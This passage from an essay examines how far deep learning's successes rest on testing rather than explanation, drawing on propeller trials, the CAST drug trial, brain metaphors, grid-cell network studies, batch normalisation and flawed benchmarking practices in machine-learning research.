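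The first tests were sound, but they didn't cover an engine under a wing, and nobody could have predicted from the scores alone that the benefit would vanish there.

### How much of this applies to deep learning

Durand could test every combination because he had only five features to vary. A developer with twenty design choices, each with two options, would need more than a million training runs to do the same, and that leaves out the choice of data. So developers test only a few combinations, and their records contain little information about the rest. This limited testing can still be useful because a few choices, such as the size of the network and the amount of data, account for much of the difference between systems.

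The propeller tests also relied on performance changing smoothly with design. If a pitch ratio of 0.7 gives a little more thrust than 0.5, then 0.6 will give something in between, so nobody needs to carve that propeller. Deep learning is partly like this, since a network's average error usually changes gradually as developers add weights or data. But training can also fail abruptly, as it does in the one-weight network when the step size passes 0.25, and the two surviving examples from the alchemy talk show that a seemingly irrelevant change can matter.

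The parts of a deep-learning system are also hard to study separately. Rahimi and Recht point out that people adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. A better optimiser may then reduce error on the training examples faster but give worse test results, because the design was chosen to suit the old optimiser.

Deep learning comes closest to the propeller work in scaling. Developers train small networks, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a much larger network. This often predicts the larger network's average error well. It is less useful for predicting whether that network will be able to do a particular task, and nobody has found an equivalent of V/ND for making that prediction.

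The biggest difference is in the conditions of use. An aeroplane's speed, its engine's speed and the density of the air are three numbers, and a wind tunnel can cover most of the combinations a pilot will meet. Requests to a chatbot don't lie along any such scale, so a tester can't try a polite question and a rude one and assume that everything in between will be fine. Vincenti's definition covers both the device and its conditions, but developers vary the device far more thoroughly than the conditions. Chapman makes a similar complaint, that researchers run too few variants of the task.

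Poggio and Gabrieli, who want to replace the alchemy with something like chemistry, compare AI today with electricity between 1800, when Volta built his battery, and 1864, when Maxwell had a theory of electromagnetism. They propose two principles that, if correct, would explain why some of the propeller conditions hold. "Sparse compositionality" means that the functions worth learning are built from small parts, each depending on only a few inputs. They argue that any function a computer can calculate efficiently must have this structure. "Genericity", which they describe as more conjectural, means roughly that these functions are stable under small changes and give gradient descent a usable signal. Even if both principles are right, they explain why networks can learn at all but don't predict how a particular network will respond to an unusual request.

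The electrical period is also a mixed precedent. Telegraph lines on land worked well for years before Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The Atlantic cable of 1858 failed within weeks, after the company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, applied very high voltages to it. The physicist William Thomson had already calculated how signals spread out in a long cable, but Whitehouse disputed the result. Experience gave people good reason to trust the telegraph over familiar distances, but not across two thousand miles of seabed, where Thomson's partial theory could have helped.

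### Drugs that work and explanations that don't

Medicine may be a better comparison than engineering, because the human body is complicated and doctors often can't explain why their treatments work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it relieves pain until 1971, when he found that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins. Few people think doctors should have refused to prescribe it for those 72 years.

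A good explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors whose hearts produced frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so it seemed obvious that they would save lives, and many doctors prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Only after confirming that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats did the investigators randomly assign the patient to continue the drug or take a placebo.

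Echt and colleagues published the results for these two drugs in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs steadied the heartbeat, as the explanation predicted, but it was a mistake to assume that this would lower the risk of death.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) builds an argument about AI on this feature of medicine. He considers a demand that a system, or the expert relying on it, be able to show why a recommendation is reasonable given what is known about causes in that field. He answers that doctors often can't do this for their own decisions, because knowledge of causes in medicine is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Where that is so, he thinks being able to explain a result can matter less than being able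 to produce it and check its accuracy. A hospital that insisted on explanations might then reject the more accurate tool and harm its patients.

CAST supports London's premise about explanations, but it also shows why accuracy may not be enough. The drugs measurably suppressed extra heartbeats, and patients died anyway. Likewise, an AI system that correctly labels 95% of scans may or may not help anyone. Critics of London's position add that patients benefit from what a doctor does with the system's output. If the doctor can't tell when the system is likely to be wrong, she may follow it when she shouldn't or ignore it when it is right. A slightly less accurate system that she can understand might then lead to better treatment.

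I think that would be a serious objection even to a very accurate system, but it does not restore the general demand for explanation.

London can accept it and ask for a trial that compares how patients fare when doctors use each system. The trial would measure results, so no one would have to explain the mechanism.

A second objection, which is harder to meet, is that an AI system and the conditions in which it is used can change after a trial. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and human bodies change very slowly, so a trial from decades ago is still informative. But developers update AI software, and hospitals buy new scanners and take in different patients. A trial supports the version that the investigators tested, on patients like those in the trial, and without some account of how the system works, it is hard to know which changes matter.

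These objections apply most strongly when no doctor stands between the system and the patient. The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

### How unexplained technologies earned trust

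People came to trust propellers because engineers had tested them across the conditions in which pilots would use them, and the charts showed where the measurements stopped. The covered engine lost its advantage when it was mounted under the Fokker's wing, a position engineers had not tested. Speed trials revealed the problem before airlines had come to depend on the design, so it did little harm.

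The tests also have to measure what people want, or something closely tied to it. Measuring a propeller's thrust meets this standard because thrust is the propeller's purpose. Extra heartbeats were only a warning sign, and a trial that counted deaths was needed to show that their disappearance was a poor measure of benefit to patients.

The device must also stay the same between testing and use, or change only in ways whose effects somebody has measured. The propeller engineers changed the size, but they then flew the large versions and found the 6 to 10% discrepancy.

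Finally, people have to be able to notice failures. Windows on Theory compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. One cipher from that period, the Vigenère, was reputed to be unbreakable until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863, some three centuries after its invention. Users could not tell whether an enemy was already reading their letters, so their long experience with the cipher was very weak evidence of its security. Researchers also took until around 1980 to link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, because so few of the children who took the drug fell ill.

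A network that reads postcodes can meet all these conditions. The post office can test it on its own mail, keep the same version running, and count the letters that come back. A chatbot that answers any question from anyone meets them much less well, since a confident wrong answer may look just like a right one. It can come closer in a particular job if its operator limits the kinds of request, tests each new version on those requests, and has someone check a sample of the answers.

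## Testing the comparison with brains and the words borrowed from psychology

Tests like those done in wind tunnels and clinical trials would matter less for AI if people could be sure that neural networks work like brains, because everyone has long experience of what brains can do. Words such as "neuron" and "learning" suggest that they do. Chapman considers this talk misleading. Psychiatrists first made the same accusation against one another, before computers existed.

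### Brain mythology in psychiatry

*A history of metaphorical brain talk in psychiatry* (Kendler, 2025) collects more than a century of cases in which doctors described mental illness in terms of the brain without explaining it. In 1892, for example, the doctor Clouston attributed insane delusions to a "diseased working of the brain convolutions". Nobody had observed a convolution working badly, so the phrase only restated in anatomical terms that the patient had a delusion.

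Theodor Meynert, a psychiatrist and brain anatomist in Vienna, built a system of this kind, and Emil Kraepelin attacked it in a lecture in 1887. According to Kraepelin, Meynert made every brain cell the seat of one idea, linked the cells with fibres, and could then explain any combination of symptoms by supposing an inhibition here and a stimulation there. A theory that fits every possible patient can't help predict anything about the next one. Adolf Meyer complained of "brain-mythology" in 1907, and Karl Jaspers used the same term in his textbook of 1913. Jaspers objected that nobody knew of a single brain process that matched a particular mental process.

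Kendler also reads brain talk more kindly, as a "promissory note", a pledge that psychiatrists will one day explain these illnesses properly. *How the brain structures the boundaries of psychiatric discourse* adds that talking about the brain helps people with very different methods work together. The name "neural network" may have done something similar for psychologists, physicists and engineers. But the promise of a future explanation is a better reason to fund research than to rely on a treatment. Kraepelin allowed that parts of Meynert's system might turn out to be true, but he thought it dangerous to rely on the system before anyone had established its foundations.

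The physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis brought the accusation to computing in *Why the Mind Is Not a Computer*, a pocket lexicon of "neuromythology". He traces the history of words such as "memory", which first described something people do. Computer scientists borrowed the word as a metaphor for part of a machine. People then forgot that it was a metaphor and took the machine's "memory" as evidence that machines are intelligent and that human thought is computation. Yet a computer's memory normally returns exactly what someone stored in it, while people partly reconstruct their memories and often change them. Tallis was mainly defending the human mind against this comparison, whereas Chapman is warning about the machines.

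### McDermott's renaming test

The AI researcher Drew McDermott had already suggested a remedy. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he made fun of several bad habits in his field and, as Ireson-Paine notes in a short appreciation of the paper, admitted to having them himself. One was to give part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A researcher who does this, he wrote, "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). McDermott thought the researcher was the person most likely to be misled. He recommended calling the program's main loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out part of what understanding involves.

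Anyone can test a claim about AI by replacing the borrowed word with a neutral label, writing down exactly what the labelled thing does, and seeing which conclusions still follow.

Suppose we rename the artificial "neuron" a G1, a unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias and applies a fixed function. Two hidden G1s are still enough to compute "exclusive or", as anyone can check with arithmetic. But "a large enough network of neurons should be able to do what a brain does" becomes "a large enough network of G1s should be able to do what a brain does", and there is no longer any obvious reason to believe it.

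"Learning" becomes G2, the adjustment of weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. The claim that the 1986 family-tree network learned to complete facts still holds, since the researchers tested it on four facts they had held back from training. G2 has usually finished before anyone uses a chatbot, so a hospital that hears that one has "learned medicine" can't infer that it will learn from its mistakes on the ward, as a junior doctor would. A correction can affect the rest of a conversation, and some software saves notes for later ones, but the weights usually stay the same until the developers train the model again.

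A current example is "reasoning", which often means that a model produces extra text before its final answer. If we call this G3 instead, the claim that G3 improves scores on mathematics problems still holds, because researchers can compare results with and without it. The claim that people can read the extra text to find out why the model gave its answer needs separate evidence, and it seems obvious only because people expect reasoning to contain reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues call the term a "wishful" analogy. They think it creates false confidence in what models can do and has led even experts into questionable research.

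The test can remove a bad reason for believing that a model has an ability, but it can't show that the ability is missing. If a model proves a theorem, the proof is just as valid when people call the process "G3" instead of "reasoning", and the process may still turn out to be reasoning.

Borrowed words can also be useful. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were spreading. They accept that these terms often help, but worry that they bring assumptions, such as that a model has to reason in ordinary language. Someone used to saying "G3" might ask sooner whether the extra text needs to be words at all.

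### Units, learning rules and wiring

The comparison with brains consists of several claims, some better supported than others. Berkeley (1997), in *Some Myths of Connectionism*, examined it part by part. He wrote for philosophers because he thought that the people who built networks mostly knew the networks' limitations. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, for example, had written in 1986 that their learning procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

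Berkeley first argued that the units in networks were unlike neurons. The neocortex alone contains about twelve kinds of neuron, while most networks used a single kind of unit. Neurons send pulses in patterns that depend on the type of cell and its recent activity, whereas a unit only passes on a number. He also said there was no evidence that neurons adjust their thresholds in the way that training adjusts biases. That objection is weaker now, because neuroscientists have found that neurons do change how easily they fire. But other research has made the units look even less like neurons. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and the network needed five to eight layers to do it well.

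The learning rule is also hard to find in the brain. Backpropagation sends error signals backwards using the same weights as the forward pass. Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, and nobody has found a second set of connections that copies the strengths of the first. Neuroscientists have proposed ways the brain might approximate backpropagation, but it is unclear whether it uses any of them. The evidence is better for some forms of reinforcement learning. In the 1990s researchers found that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to the difference between the reward the animal expected and the reward it got, and a learning rule from computer science uses the same quantity. This likeness is much more useful than the word "neuron", because the measurements could have shown that it was wrong.

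The wiring varies from one design to another. Berkeley noted that the usual practice of connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next does not match the cortex. Networks for images have a better claim to be brain-like, because Kunihiko Fukushima based an early one on what physiologists had found about vision in cats, and later designs kept some of its features. The transformer, the design behind most chatbots, came out of work on machine translation.

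A weaker claim is that networks are more like brains than other AI programs are. Berkeley found this more plausible. Engineers can add pulses or several kinds of unit to a network, but it is hard to see how they could make a list of if-then rules more biological. But he pointed out that being able to make a network more brain-like doesn't mean it is brain-like now.

Comparisons with brains can encourage people to trust a network to generalise as a person would. Berkeley imagined a network trained to recognise dogs and furniture. If the only three-legged object in its training set was a stool, the network might group a three-legged dog with the stools and predict that it doesn't bark. He added that two networks with the same design and training can generalise differently just because they started from different random weights. Networks have become much better at generalising since 1997, but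 people still have to test each network on the task they want it to do.

### Eleven thousand networks that learned to navigate

Even if its units are crude, a network might develop the same internal representations as a brain because it has to solve the same problem. The best-studied example is the grid cell, a neuron that fires whenever an animal is at one of many points that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells help animals keep track of where they are from their own movements, an ability called path integration. From 2018, several teams reported that networks trained to do this had developed grid cells too. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues also reported, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, that trained networks fitted recordings from real neurons significantly better than models designed by hand.

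In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test how often networks trained to navigate develop units resembling grid cells. Each network received a starting point in a simulated room 2.2 metres square and a series of velocities, and had to work out its position. The researchers varied the architecture, the activation function, the learning rule and the form of the network's answer. They counted a network as a successful navigator if its error was below 10 centimetres. They used a lenient test for grid cells, counting a network as possibly having them if a single unit scored above a threshold. Most of the networks learned to navigate, but few had any grid-like units.

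The form of the networks' answer mattered most to whether grids appeared. Grids did not appear when networks had to give coordinates, or when each output stood for one patch of floor and its activity faded with distance. They appeared when the modellers chose outputs that were active at one patch and suppressed in a ring around it, and the width of this pattern determined the spacing of the grid. These outputs were meant to represent place cells, another kind of neuron involved in navigation, but real place cells don't have the suppressed ring. The result was also fragile. With a closely related form of output, the team ran 1,086 networks at settings where theory predicted grids. Only one did better than the favoured output, and two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

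The criticised team had a good answer to part of this. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that their theory had correctly predicted where grid cells appeared and where they did not. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this theory was about the chosen outputs and had little to do with navigation. Simple networks trained on those outputs could develop grids even without information about movement.

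Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and find something right on both sides. They don't think the need for finely tuned settings is fatal, because the brain could use those settings. They see the unrealistic outputs as a bigger problem. But they conclude that path integration is an essential part of the explanation, because models without it produce grids that point in different directions, while the grids of neighbouring cells in the brain line up. Models that combine path integration with an accurate code for position and some biological limits on activity reliably produce grids.

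They also describe a difference that the grid patterns alone would not reveal. In networks of the standard design, units active in stripes across the room seem to do the navigating, and the network still works without its grid units. In the leading model of the brain, grid cells are vital to navigation. A trained network can therefore contain units that look like the brain's and still solve the problem differently.

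### Scores for likeness to the brain

Researchers often measure this kind of likeness with a score. They might record people's brain activity during a story, give the same story to a language model, and fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the numbers inside the model. The formula may predict well because the model and the brain process language in similar ways, or because the model supplies so many numbers to fit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that studies of navigation, vision and hearing all found higher scores for networks whose activity varied in more independent ways.

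One way to test a comparison between a model and the brain is to see how well a meaningless substitute for the model scores. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared real model features with substitutes that included random numbers and the model's own numbers shifted in time so that they no longer matched the words. The real features beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but they never beat both the baseline and the best substitute.

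Jia also checked whether the method could detect a real likeness. In one dataset, repeated recordings of brain activity passed one of the main tests when compared with each other, but a comparison between people in another dataset did not. The study reanalysed existing data under strict rules, and Jia doesn't rule out that a language model could resemble a brain.

Other recent work supports this. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that deliberately destroying the correspondence between model and brain in the data still left 83 to 92% of the original score. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) reviews further doubts, including that the variation in such scores can be no larger than the variation between individual subjects. A claim that a model is "90% brain-like" is hard to interpret without the score for a scrambled version.

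### What a network can represent and what it will learn

Some arguments for neural networks appeal to mathematics instead of biology. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. They showed that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy.

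A network with a single input shows why this works. It can add the outputs of three rectified linear units, which have biases of 0, −1 and −2, using weights of 1, −2 and 1. The total rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 when the input reaches 2, and is 0 everywhere else, so its graph looks like a tent. A row of overlapping tents of different heights can follow any smooth curve in short straight lines, and narrower tents follow it more closely.

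The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. The network may also have to be impossibly large. If this method needs 100 tents for one input, it needs 100 to the power of ten, or a hundred billion billion, for ten inputs. (Cleverer constructions do far better for many useful functions.)

The theorem also gives no reason to expect a network to learn the right function. It covers every continuous curve that passes through the training examples, including those that are badly wrong between them. A large enough lookup table can also approximate any such function, but that doesn't mean it will learn the right one. Similarly, the networks in the navigation study could represent a grid, since some did when the modellers chose the right outputs, but most learned to navigate without one.

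### Bad arguments for things that work

An argument for neural networks can be bad even if the networks work. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticised people who expected networks to be intelligent because they resembled the brain. He thought a typical network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and he asked why nobody compared it to an earthworm's brain. People had built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs, and the machines didn't fly. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew because its wings pushed air downwards, which an engineer can explain without referring to birds.

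Yudkowsky was right in 2008 that neural networks' resemblance to the brain was a poor reason to expect them to succeed. But four years later a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and networks have since become the basis of nearly all the most capable AI systems, though their units are hardly more like neurons than they were then. This success doesn't refute his point about analogies, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from that point that networks would fail. A bad argument for a prediction isn't evidence against it, so the prediction has to be judged on other evidence.

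A weak analogy can also suggest something worth trying, as the cat's visual system did for Fukushima, and experiments can then show whether it works.

### Whether talk of magic excuses the makers

Some people describe neural networks as too mysterious to compare with anything. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) cite the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who called deep learning "a kind of magic", and a journalist who saw "genius" in a strange move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Campolo and Crawford argue that such talk, together with claims of superhuman accuracy, shields the makers from responsibility by letting them claim that no one could have foreseen the harm their systems do.

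Their most worrying example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. It was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation. If we apply McDermott's test and drop the claim of superhuman perception, the finding is that a formula sorted photographs of white people from one dating site fairly well. People choose such photographs carefully, so the formula may have relied partly on grooming or pose, and it might do much worse on passport photographs.

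One reply to Campolo and Crawford is that not understanding an AI system is a poor excuse for avoiding responsibility, even when nobody does understand it. A company that sells a drug nobody understands still has to test it and report the harm it does. The makers of an AI system choose its data, tests and customers, and they can answer for those choices without explaining its weights. When researchers admit their ignorance, they may even make blame harder to avoid, because the company can't then say it had good grounds to expect the system to behave well in cases it never tested. Campolo and Crawford accept that much human knowledge is hard to put into words and that a theory of deep learning may come. Their warning applies best to a company that uses this lack of understanding to avoid questions it could answer, such as whose photographs it used and how often the system was wrong.

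## Testing explanations of why training methods work

Researchers can explain a method wrongly even if they never compare it to a brain. A good score can show that a training method works, but many explanations of why it works can fit the same score. The best-studied example is batch normalisation, which Rahimi meant to praise in his alchemy talk. It made training much faster in 2015, and researchers widely accepted its inventors' explanation until a 2018 experiment gave them good reason to doubt it.

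### What batch normalisation does

Developers usually train a network on small groups of examples, or mini-batches, and adjust the weights after each group. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's total by comparing it with the same unit's totals for the other examples in the group. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, define it in two steps. For a total x, the first step is:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

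Here μ is the mean of the unit's totals over the mini-batch, σ² is their variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second step is y = γx̂ + β, where γ and β are two more numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose a unit's totals for four photographs are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean and variance are both 5, so the first step turns the totals into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the original numbers were better for the task, training could restore them by setting γ to √5 and β to 5. After training, the network uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance, so its output for one photograph doesn't depend on which others are processed with it.

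With batch normalisation, an image classifier reached its old accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. According to a talk by Ioffe, summarised in the blog post *BatchNorm ten years on* (kyscg, 2025), Google's image network had taken a month to train on ordinary processors. Batch normalisation halved that time, and the larger step sizes it allowed eventually cut it to three days.

A network's layers train together, so when training changes the weights of an early layer, the inputs to later layers change too, and those layers have to adapt. Ioffe and Szegedy, who invented batch normalisation, called this "internal covariate shift". The shift could also push sigmoid units onto the flat parts of their curve, where the gradient almost vanishes. Batch normalisation holds each unit's mean and variance steady, so they concluded that it speeds up training by reducing the shift.

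This was a sensible guess, but the 2015 paper presented it as more than a guess. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) points out that the paper never specified how to measure the shift, which made the claim hard to check. Other researchers then repeated the claim as "well-known".

### Putting the shift back

If batch normalisation works by reducing the shift, then putting the shift back should undo the benefit. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this by training three versions of an image network on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs that Glorot and colleagues had used. The first was ordinary, the second had batch normalisation, and the third had batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise changed the mean and spread of every unit's output by a different amount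 at each training step. The noisy version's later layers received less stable inputs than the ordinary network's, but it still trained almost as well as the version with batch normalisation alone, and much better than the ordinary one.

The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all, so unstable inputs can do harm. But the experiment undermines the claim that batch normalisation helps by making the inputs stable. A defender of that claim might answer that each normalisation step removes some of the noise from the layer before, so the team never fully restored the shift.

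Their second experiment partly answers this objection. They measured how much a layer's gradient changes after the earlier layers take their own training step, which is a fairly direct measure of how much the layer has to readjust. Batch normalisation often increased this change. In a simplified 25-layer network without activation functions, the gradients hardly changed in the ordinary version. In the normalised version, the gradients before and after were nearly unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

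### The second explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation works by making the error change more smoothly as the weights change. The one-weight network from the first section shows why this would help. Its gradient changes by 8 whenever its weight changes by 1, and researchers call this figure the sharpness. Training works for any step size below 2 divided by the sharpness, which is 0.25 here. If the sharpness were 4, any step size below 0.5 would work. The team measured smoother changes in networks with batch normalisation and proved a version of the result under simplifying assumptions.

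*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) cast doubt on this explanation too. When researchers trained networks on all the examples at once, the sharpness usually rose to about 2 divided by the step size and stayed near that value. This happened with and without batch normalisation, so the normalised networks were no smoother along the training path. One of the 2018 measurements had compared gradients over a distance 30 times longer than the training steps. Over the actual steps, the difference between networks with and without normalisation disappeared, although the normalised networks still trained faster.

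The direct comparison used only 5,000 photographs, and most developers train on mini-batches, so its findings may not be conclusive. The difference at long distances is also real and may explain why batch normalisation tolerates larger steps.

Nobody has yet settled why normalisation works. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) still introduced internal covariate shift as "a known issue for deep neural nets". In *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, Than (2025) describes the mechanism as "largely unexplained" and suggests another explanation, that normalisation limits how sharply a network's output can respond to a small change in its input, with the effect multiplying from layer to layer. Than's proofs cover fairly simple networks and assume that the inputs to each normalisation step vary a lot.

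Some networks may not need normalisation. Most transformers use a related technique, layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within a single example instead of across a mini-batch. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) reports that replacing it with tanh(αx), an S-shaped curve with one adjustable number, gave results that were as good or better. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a better curve, found by search, that outperformed normalisation on images, speech and DNA. Squashing extreme values may be most of what transformers need from normalisation, but that doesn't explain what batch normalisation does in image networks.

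In July 2025 the conference ICML gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time award for their 2015 paper on batch normalisation. According to kyscg, Ioffe's talk covered later research for and against the explanations people had given for why the method worked. The award was well deserved because the method sped up training, and people who wanted only speed lost nothing by believing the wrong explanation. But that explanation could have misled anyone who used it to design the next method, because it gave them no reason to try kinds of normalisation that make a layer's inputs less stable than in an ordinary network. Santurkar and colleagues tried some of these and found that they worked about as well as batch normalisation.

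### Four faults and how to catch them

Lipton and Steinhardt use batch normalisation to illustrate the first of four faults they see in machine-learning papers, presenting speculation as explanation. They include examples from their own work. They accept speculation that is presented as speculation, and they praise the paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. That paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction, but only in a section labelled "Motivation". To catch the fault in a less careful paper, researchers need an experiment like the one with noise, in which they restore whatever the method is supposed to remove.

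Researchers also often change several things at once and report the total gain without finding out which change produced it. In a proper ablation, they would remove each change in turn and retrain the system. Suppose a system with three changes scores 75. If it scores 71 without the first change, but still 75 when only the second or only the third is removed, the first is probably responsible for most of the gain. But Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and it can mislead. If the second and third changes fix the same problem, removing either one alone makes no difference, and a careless reader may conclude that both are useless.

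Ablation also won't reveal whether researchers tried fifty settings for their own method and only one for its rival. To rule this out, they need a tuned baseline, which is the best existing method, tuned as much as the new one. Lipton and Steinhardt describe how Melis and colleagues did this for the LSTM, a type of network for text that had hardly changed since 1997. With careful tuning, the LSTM beat several more elaborate designs whose inventors had attributed their gains to architecture.

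Lipton and Steinhardt call the third fault "mathiness", meaning mathematics that impresses readers without making anything clearer. Their main example is Adam, a popular version of gradient descent that adapts the step size separately for each weight. The paper that introduced Adam included a theorem about convex problems, in which the error has no separate valleys to get stuck in. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and the proof was also wrong. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar built a small convex problem on which Adam settles on the worst available answer. An ablation could not have exposed the mistake, because Adam's scores didn't depend on the theorem, but testing Adam on convex problems chosen to be difficult for it could have. Adam is still useful, and in 2025 ICLR, another leading conference, gave its inventors a Test of Time award.

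The last fault is misleading language, which McDermott's renaming test also addresses. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a test of "reading comprehension" based on news stories. A later study found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions and that only 2% required several. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. An ablation that deleted all but one sentence of each story could have revealed this. A simple baseline would also have helped, because simpler models turned out to beat the complicated ones built for the test.

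### Eighty-one papers on pruning

These faults do the most damage when they affect a whole line of research. Pruning means removing weights from a trained network so that it is smaller and needs less computation to run. A typical method scores each weight by importance, deletes the lowest-scoring weights, and trains the network a little more to recover the lost accuracy. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, hoping to find the best method.

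They couldn't tell, because the papers used 49 datasets and 132 architectures, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one. Researchers had also reinvented old methods. A well-known 2015 paper brought back deleting the smallest weights, a method already published in 1989.

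Blalock and colleagues mainly concluded that the pruning papers they reviewed made progress hard to measure, even over three decades. They also found that later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* quotes a summary from the journal Science that there was "no clear evidence of performance improvements over a 10-year period", which is easy to misread as a finding that pruning had not improved. Many of the papers confirmed that pruning can shrink a network a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy.

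An ablation of the scoring rule would have made each new pruning method much easier to judge. Researchers could replace the importance scores with random ones, keep the extra training the same, and measure how much accuracy the network loses. The obvious baseline is the 1989 method, applied to the same starting network. The comparison should cover several network sizes, because one method may be better for light pruning and another for heavy pruning. Someone who only wants a small, accurate network should also compare pruned networks with ones that were small to begin with. Blalock and colleagues found that pruned networks rarely beat an unpruned network with a better design.

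### Whether practice has improved

Lipton and Steinhardt thought in 2018 that the field had already become much better at some things, such as making its results reproducible. But researchers were still publishing unfair comparisons seven years later. A single training run can cost millions of dollars, so language-model developers have a strong incentive to find a faster training rule. Many researchers have reported rules that beat AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 training rules, searching thoroughly for good settings for each, and most of the reported advantage over AdamW disappeared.

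The ranking of the rules also often changed during training, so researchers who stopped early could pick the wrong winner even if they had tuned every rule well. The best alternatives were still faster than AdamW, but their lead shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion weights they were 1.1 times as fast. That would shorten a training run by about 9%, which is useful but much less than the earlier claims suggested. The tests didn't include larger models, so they can't show whether the lead disappears altogether.

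*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) still treats weak baselines as a problem and lists nine things researchers should tune before claiming to beat AdamW, from the step size to the numerical precision. It also warns against the opposite mistake of testing a new rule with settings chosen for AdamW, which can make the new rule look worse than it is. Researchers now know how to run a fair comparison and sometimes do, but a claim that a new method is faster deserves little confidence until someone has tested it this way.

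### Networks that can memorise random labels

Researchers have also had to give up a much broader explanation, which was that networks do well on examples they haven't seen because their design and training effectively limit them to a short list of simple rules, despite their huge number of weights. This explanation relied on sound statistics. Suppose somebody looks for a rule that answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they have only eight useless rules to try, the chance that one gets all 20 right by luck is less than one in 100,000, so a perfect fit is good evidence that a rule isn't useless. With a million useless rules to try, one will probably fit by luck, so a perfect fit is very weak evidence.

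*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes a simple test of this idea. Researchers gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a random label from the ten categories, so a frog might be labeled a truck. They then trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings they had used for the correct ones. The networks learned every label in the training set, but on new photographs they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing.

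A network limited to simple rules could not have matched the random labels. There are 10 to the power of 50,000 ways to label the 50,000 training photographs, and a short list of rules can match only a tiny fraction of those. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the older account predicts many mistakes on the training photographs when the labels are random, but the networks made almost none. Yet the same networks, trained with the same settings on the true labels, do well on new photographs. The universal approximation theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, whereas in these experiments gradient descent found them.

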